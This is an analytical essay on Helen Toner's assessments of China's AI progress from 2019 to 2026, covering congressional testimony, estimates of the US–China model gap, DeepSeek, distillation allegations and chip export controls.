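The comparison mattered most for policy, because officials who think of AI as a kind of rocket will naturally try to keep it at home by limiting foreign students, joint research or exports. Toner expected such broad measures to backfire. American laboratories would make slower progress if they could not share work freely, and researchers would leave, since they could easily find jobs in Canada, Britain or China. Few of them would see the need for secrecy in a field whose uses were overwhelmingly civilian. As a sign of how they might react, she mentioned the anger earlier in 2019 when OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. She thought a government would get a worse reception than OpenAI, which was a laboratory researchers knew and had explained its reasons.

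Several commissioners worried that China would let Americans do the research and then take the results. Toner answered that AI was unlike rocket fuel, where a Chinese scientist could carry home a formula and use it at once. Almost all interesting AI research was already free online, she said, so a student gained little by coming to the United States to get it. She added that China could not take the strength of companies such as Google and Facebook, whose free programming tools, TensorFlow and PyTorch, were the most widely used in the world, including in China.

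This reply is more convincing about students than about national advantage. If Chinese companies can read American research as soon as it appears, a lead in research is worth less than the 2018 review implied. Chinese developers also benefited from the free tools. Her better argument, that the people were more valuable than the papers, is again about immigration.

Toner did not oppose every restriction. She recommended three tests from Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, under which a technology deserves tighter control if it is essential to military systems, if few people outside the United States and like-minded countries understand it, and if the United States is truly ahead. Toner thought that the vast majority of AI research met none of them. On Xinjiang, she argued that the surveillance relied on widely available tools, so controls on AI would not stop it.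 Kania disagreed, calling surveillance technology central to the repression. When a commissioner asked whether Toner would bar Americans from investing in the companies involved, she first said that she did not know enough to answer. When he pressed her, she said that such a ban should probably be at the top of the list.

### Beijing and borrowed research

Toner told Wiblin and Harris that she had prepared for the hearing by scrolling through draft reports by her colleagues at CSET and was "just cribbing all of their answers". In her written testimony, she refers readers to forthcoming CSET work on data and on immigration.

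Ding's influence is older and probably larger. His GovAI report *Deciphering China's AI Dream* came out in March 2018, eight months before the review, and he told the commissioners that his account of Chinese policy drew heavily on it. He described the 2017 plan to them as a "wish list" from the central government, which local governments rushed to fill. Fifteen of China's 31 provincial-level governments issued AI plans within a year, and their combined targets for 2020 were nearly three times the national target. Ding expected parts of the plan to fall short, as earlier plans for chips and robots had. The review presents the same view of state funding. Nobody outside the trio can say who wrote which sentence, but Ding was the one with a published study on this subject.

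Ding, Toner and Zwetsloot worked closely together, so their evidence can look more independent than it was. For example, Ding testified that American companies had a sizeable lead in self-driving cars, but his footnote cites the review he wrote with the other two, which reports this as Lee's opinion.

Toner's stay in Beijing contributed much less to her arguments than published evidence did. It gave her the story about internships and a sense that people there seldom talked about a race. She also drew on her use of WeChat there for an argument about privacy. In the Future of Life Institute podcast, she suggested that the app had struggled to spread beyond China and the Chinese diaspora partly because users knew that the government could see their messages. If she was right, Chinese companies were losing customers abroad because of weak privacy, and Western countries could protect their citizens'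 data without falling behind. At the hearing, the vice chairman mentioned the stay when introducing Toner. Toner said in one sentence that she had discussed AI with researchers and engineers in China, and none of the commissioners asked her what they had said.

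## Chinese language models and her views since 2023

In 2019 Toner had set language models aside as outside her day job. By 2023 they had become the usual test of which country was ahead in AI, and American executives were citing China as a reason not to regulate them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned the Senate in May 2023 that regulation could slow American companies so much that China would make faster progress. Eric Schmidt had said in 2021 that China was "not busy stopping things because of regulation".

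### The 2023 article

Toner disagreed, although she was on the board of Altman's company at the time. *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (Toner, Xiao and Ding 2023), published in *Foreign Affairs* that June, argued that Chinese language models lagged too far behind American ones, and depended on them too much, to justify the fear.

They based their estimate of the lag on conversations with Chinese AI researchers, who said the country's models were at least two or three years behind, and perhaps more. They supported this with examples of hype. WuDao 2.0, a 2021 model from the Beijing Academy of AI, had ten times as many parameters (the numbers inside a model that determine its output) as OpenAI's GPT-3, but it combined several models, which inflated the count. Baidu launched its chatbot, Ernie Bot, with prerecorded demonstrations, and users found that it struggled with basic sums. The Beijing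 Academy also published a long survey of the field, and a Google researcher found that large sections had been copied from foreign papers.

Toner and her co-authors also described obstacles that Chinese companies would find hard to remove. Seventeen Chinese models had used chips from the American company Nvidia, and only three had used Chinese chips. These figures probably come from a study of 26 Chinese models by Ding and Jenny Xiao, which the podcast Your Undivided Attention lists alongside its interview with Ding. Censorship was another obstacle, because developers cannot reliably control what a language model will write. One Chinese chief executive joked to Xiao that the models could not even count to ten, since eight and nine together suggest 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square protests. Draft rules from April 2023 would also have made developers verify that their training data was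 true, which is close to impossible for text collected from across the web.

From this they concluded that Congress could regulate AI without losing the lead to China. They compared the alarm about China's AI to the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" of the Cold War, when American officials based policy on inflated estimates of Soviet strength.

The chip count was systematic, but the other evidence on the lag was fairly weak. A bad product launch and a plagiarised survey show that some Chinese claims were inflated, but they do not show how many years behind China's best laboratories were. The article nevertheless stated flatly that China trailed by "years, not months".

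### DeepSeek's R1

That statement held for about a year and a half. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering. Within a week DeepSeek's iPhone app had overtaken ChatGPT, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. In her first response, Toner told Goldman (2025) that DeepSeek was a "fast follower, not leading the pack", as quoted in the Fortune article *OpenAI ex–board member Helen Toner says revoking ban on Nvidia AI chip*.

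She gave more detail in the 80,000 Hours interview, recorded in September 2025 and published that November. She said a gap of two to three years was "clearly not right anymore", but that people who now mocked the estimate and saw no gap at all were also overstating their case. R1 had surprised her. She put it about three months behind o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and called that the smallest gap anyone had observed. She also cited Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, who had argued that the first reasoning models needed little computing power and would be the easiest to copy. OpenAI had previewed a better reasoning model, o3, in December 2024, and nine months later she knew of no Chinese equivalent. She estimated the overall gap at six to twelve months, possibly longer.

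She was probably too generous about R1 and too harsh about what followed. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) puts R1 130 days behind, counting from 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released a preview of o1. The nine-month gap for o3 is counted from the day OpenAI announced it. The gap is five months if counted from April 2025, when the public could first use the full model.

R1 also makes the 2023 estimate look too high even for 2023. If Chinese models were two years behind in June 2023, they matched American models from mid-2021. To be 130 days behind by January 2025, Chinese developers would have had to cover about 39 months of American progress in 19 months. Followers can move fast because they know what works, but some of that apparent speed is probably because the 2023 estimate overstated the gap.

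David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, made the criticism most bluntly. In Tom's Hardware's *White House crypto and AI adviser warns China catching up*, he said that people had thought Chinese models were years behind before DeepSeek, and then realised the gap was only months. He was speaking of people in general, but his description fits the 2023 article exactly. In American Affairs, Gregory and Hammond similarly treat DeepSeek as an example of Chinese AI surprising America.

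Gregory Allen, who wrote the CSIS report, found that some of DeepSeek's improvements to algorithms and model design were "genuinely new", as Fortune (2025) reported. This weakens the 2023 article's claim that Chinese progress relied heavily on reproducing and tweaking foreign research. Allen thought it unrealistic to expect an American lead of more than a year or two, even with very aggressive export controls.

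Toner replied in the 80,000 Hours interview that the article's point had always been regulation, not the number, and that she still stood behind it. This is only partly convincing, because a country that is years ahead can delay much longer without losing its lead than one that is months ahead. The article also made an argument that doesn't depend on the number. It compared Chinese developers to a cyclist in the leaders' slipstream, who would slow down if the leaders did.

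### The gap in late 2026

Raschka's figures are the most recent. He uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that scores models from different years on one scale. For each major open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download and run, he finds the date when a publicly available closed model first matched its score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 337 points. The overall leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, had 368. An earlier Claude had reached Kimi's score 64 days before Moonshot released the weights in November, and 93 days before Raschka's comparison. The lag depends a good deal on the date of the comparison, because it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model.

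Other measures give longer lags:

| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, a research group | General capability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) | Length of task a model can complete, September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* | Cybersecurity skills | 6–7 months |

All of these compare open models with closed ones, not China with the United States. They work as a proxy because the best open models are now Chinese and the best closed ones American, but they leave out anything that companies in either country have not released. They may also overstate the open models' abilities, because developers can prepare, deliberately or not, for tests whose questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months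 on those tests and eight to ten months on tests whose questions are secret.

Specialists give similar estimates. Kyle Chan told a House committee in written testimony in April 2026 that Chinese models trailed by "several months or more". Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, put the gap at about six months in October, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). Samm Sacks, whose tests for export controls Toner had recommended in 2019, called the gap "narrow and fragile" in *As the world debates the risks of AI*, an interview with Chan and Castillo (2026).

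Toner's estimate of six to twelve months was therefore reasonable for 2025 and is probably somewhat high for the end of 2026. The gap has not grown as she thought it might, and Mozilla's data suggest that it could close. The length of task that open models can handle has been doubling every 3.9 months, against 5.5 for closed models, and if both rates held, open models would catch up in under a year. Short trends like these seldom last, though. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, instead expects a lag of up to nine months.

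Schmidt's forecast has been less accurate than Toner's. He predicted that China would catch up by 2020 and pull ahead by 2025. But Chinese laboratories spent the three years after 2020 building systems similar to GPT-3, and no measure in this report shows their best models ahead in 2025 or since. It is too early to judge his prediction for 2030.

### Training on American models' outputs

How much the narrow gap shows about China depends on how Chinese companies narrowed it. One method is distillation, in which developers collect a strong model's answers and train a weaker model to imitate them. Distillation is legal and common, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to build competitors. The debate over it became more heated after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Fedasiuk (2026) wrote in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that the release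 had squeezed a year of unresolved policy debate into a single news cycle.

In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and three other Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, describes millions of requests since at least late 2024, many sent through resellers that hid who was asking. It says that DeepSeek used the answers to train R1, and that distillation is the core of the companies' strategy rather than a supplement to it.

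Reuters then reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, and AsiaOne published the findings in *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In one 2024 case, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers disagreed, saying distillation was one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms and data.

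The documents show that distillation is widespread, but not how much of the progress it explains. Nobody outside the companies can retrain Kimi K3.1 Pro without American models' answers to see how much worse it would be. Allen's finding about DeepSeek suggests that distillation doesn't explain nearly all of the progress, since a company can't learn a new model design by copying another model's answers.

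If the agencies are even partly right, the slipstream argument of 2023 has held up much better than the estimate of two to three years. In the December essay *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) make nearly the same argument. They separate what China produces with its own chips, people and data from what it gets from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and espionage, and ask how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. To the extent that Chinese companies rely on American models' answers, they would slow down too, though nobody knows by how much.

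The dispute also bears on Toner's older argument that consumer data are of little use for other tasks. Chinese companies that wanted better language models went to some trouble to get answers from American ones, which is roughly what one would expect if she was right.

Her argument about research has held up less well. The United States still leads in discovery, but that now seems to put it only a few months ahead. On talent, she told Goldman that China was still at a disadvantage, and that restrictive American immigration policy was helping China recruit. In the 80,000 Hours interview she said that immigrants make up at least 30% or 40% of most groups in American high tech, and sometimes well over half. Those figures show how much the United States would lose by keeping people out, but not where the best Chinese AI researchers now study and work. Moonshot and DeepSeek evidently have enough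 of them.

### Chips

In 2019 Toner opposed broad restrictions on AI research but accepted narrow ones on technology that few other countries could supply. She makes a similar argument for controlling chipmaking equipment. She told 80,000 Hours that a ban on selling a country light bulbs would be pointless, because it could buy them elsewhere. But only one company, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Without them China struggles to build its own chip industry and continues to depend on American chips. CSET identified this chokepoint in 2019, and she thinks governments have since neglected it because they were busy arguing about the chips themselves.

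She is much less sure about the chip controls that the United States imposed in October 2022. She told Goldman that she had "mixed feelings" and that it was an open question whether they were wise, but that revoking them would be a "huge victory" for China. She reasoned that the controls had already harmed the United States by alerting China to the importance of chips and giving manufacturers everywhere a reason to avoid American parts. If that harm is permanent, her argument makes sense, since lifting the controls would give up their benefit without undoing the harm. The argument is weaker if the controls are still pushing Chinese customers towards Huawei, the main Chinese maker of AI chips. Toner told 80,000 Hours that she had not seen good evidence either way.

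The evidence on China's progress in making its own AI chips is now mixed. According to *Where Are They Now*, a post in the newsletter Eye on China, the country made 41% of its own AI chips by 2025, up from less than 10% in 2020. In January 2026 its government told customs agents to block imports of Nvidia's H200, and by late April Nvidia had not sold one there. But Chinese chips are considerably worse. Feith, of the Hudson Institute, estimates that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and says the ratio could reach 17 by 2027. Toner adds that Huawei's earlier progress was partly a trick, because it had used a front company to get the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make its chips.

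The controls have not kept Chinese models years behind. Two of Toner's colleagues, John Bansemer and Kyle Miller, think the resulting shortage probably prompted some of DeepSeek's efficiencies, according to CSET. But Colin Kahl estimates in Foreign Affairs that American companies still hold about 70% of the world's computing power for AI and Chinese companies about 10%. Companies need computing power to run models for millions of customers as well as to train them. On 16 November 2026, the US government announced further restrictions.

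Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* lists CSET, which Toner helped to build, among the organisations that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking on China and chips. CSET may therefore have strengthened the policy side of a race whose framing she disputes.

### Shanghai, and what China's leaders expect

Toner returned to China in the summer of 2025, after several years away, to spend five days at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET*, she described a huge stage, flashing lights, and robots that roamed the floor while children petted them. She drew hardly any conclusions from the conference about the state of Chinese AI. She made more of a discussion whose Chinese organisers disagreed about whether to cover only superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, or economic development too.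 She thought this helped explain why the US and Chinese governments were not negotiating over superintelligence, since they had not agreed on what the problem was.

Toner bases her view of China's leaders on other people's research. She told 80,000 Hours that she had seen little evidence that the leadership was pursuing human-level AI as single-mindedly as the leading American companies or DeepSeek. She was siding with the sceptic in a written debate in ChinaTalk. Her own colleagues William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang stress that China is pursuing both human-level AI and everyday applications. China's aims are harder to judge because Chinese uses the same term for human-level "general" AI and ordinary general-purpose AI.

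Toner readily described the United States and China as competing, but she thought AI would have a finish line, as a race does, only if the first system able to improve itself gave its owner a lasting lead. She also doubted that American companies could stop China from stealing their best models, and such theft would make being first less valuable.

### Open models, adoption and factories

China leads in open models. Raschka puts the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, about three months behind China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Of the most important open releases listed in *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), two of the eight from 2023 and 2024 were Chinese, as were nine of the ten since. In 2025, Toner told ChinaTalk that Chinese open models were one of the biggest threats to American companies' market share, and she signed a call for better American ones.

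She had also conceded that China was ahead in facial recognition. She told the Washington Post, in remarks that CSET reproduces, that the Chinese government "threw open the door" to its data and that American companies had invested less.

China's adoption of AI is harder to judge. Through its "AI Plus" plan, the Chinese government aims to put AI into manufacturing, healthcare and other sectors. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing on things other than having the best model, partly because they lack chips. Toner compared AI with electricity in 2019, and by that standard adoption should matter more than a three-month lead on an index.

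Toner now seems most worried about manufacturing. She told 80,000 Hours that if AI led to a vast expansion of energy, data centres and robot production, China was "really well poised" to make the most of it. She wanted CSET to study this, but it had not yet started.
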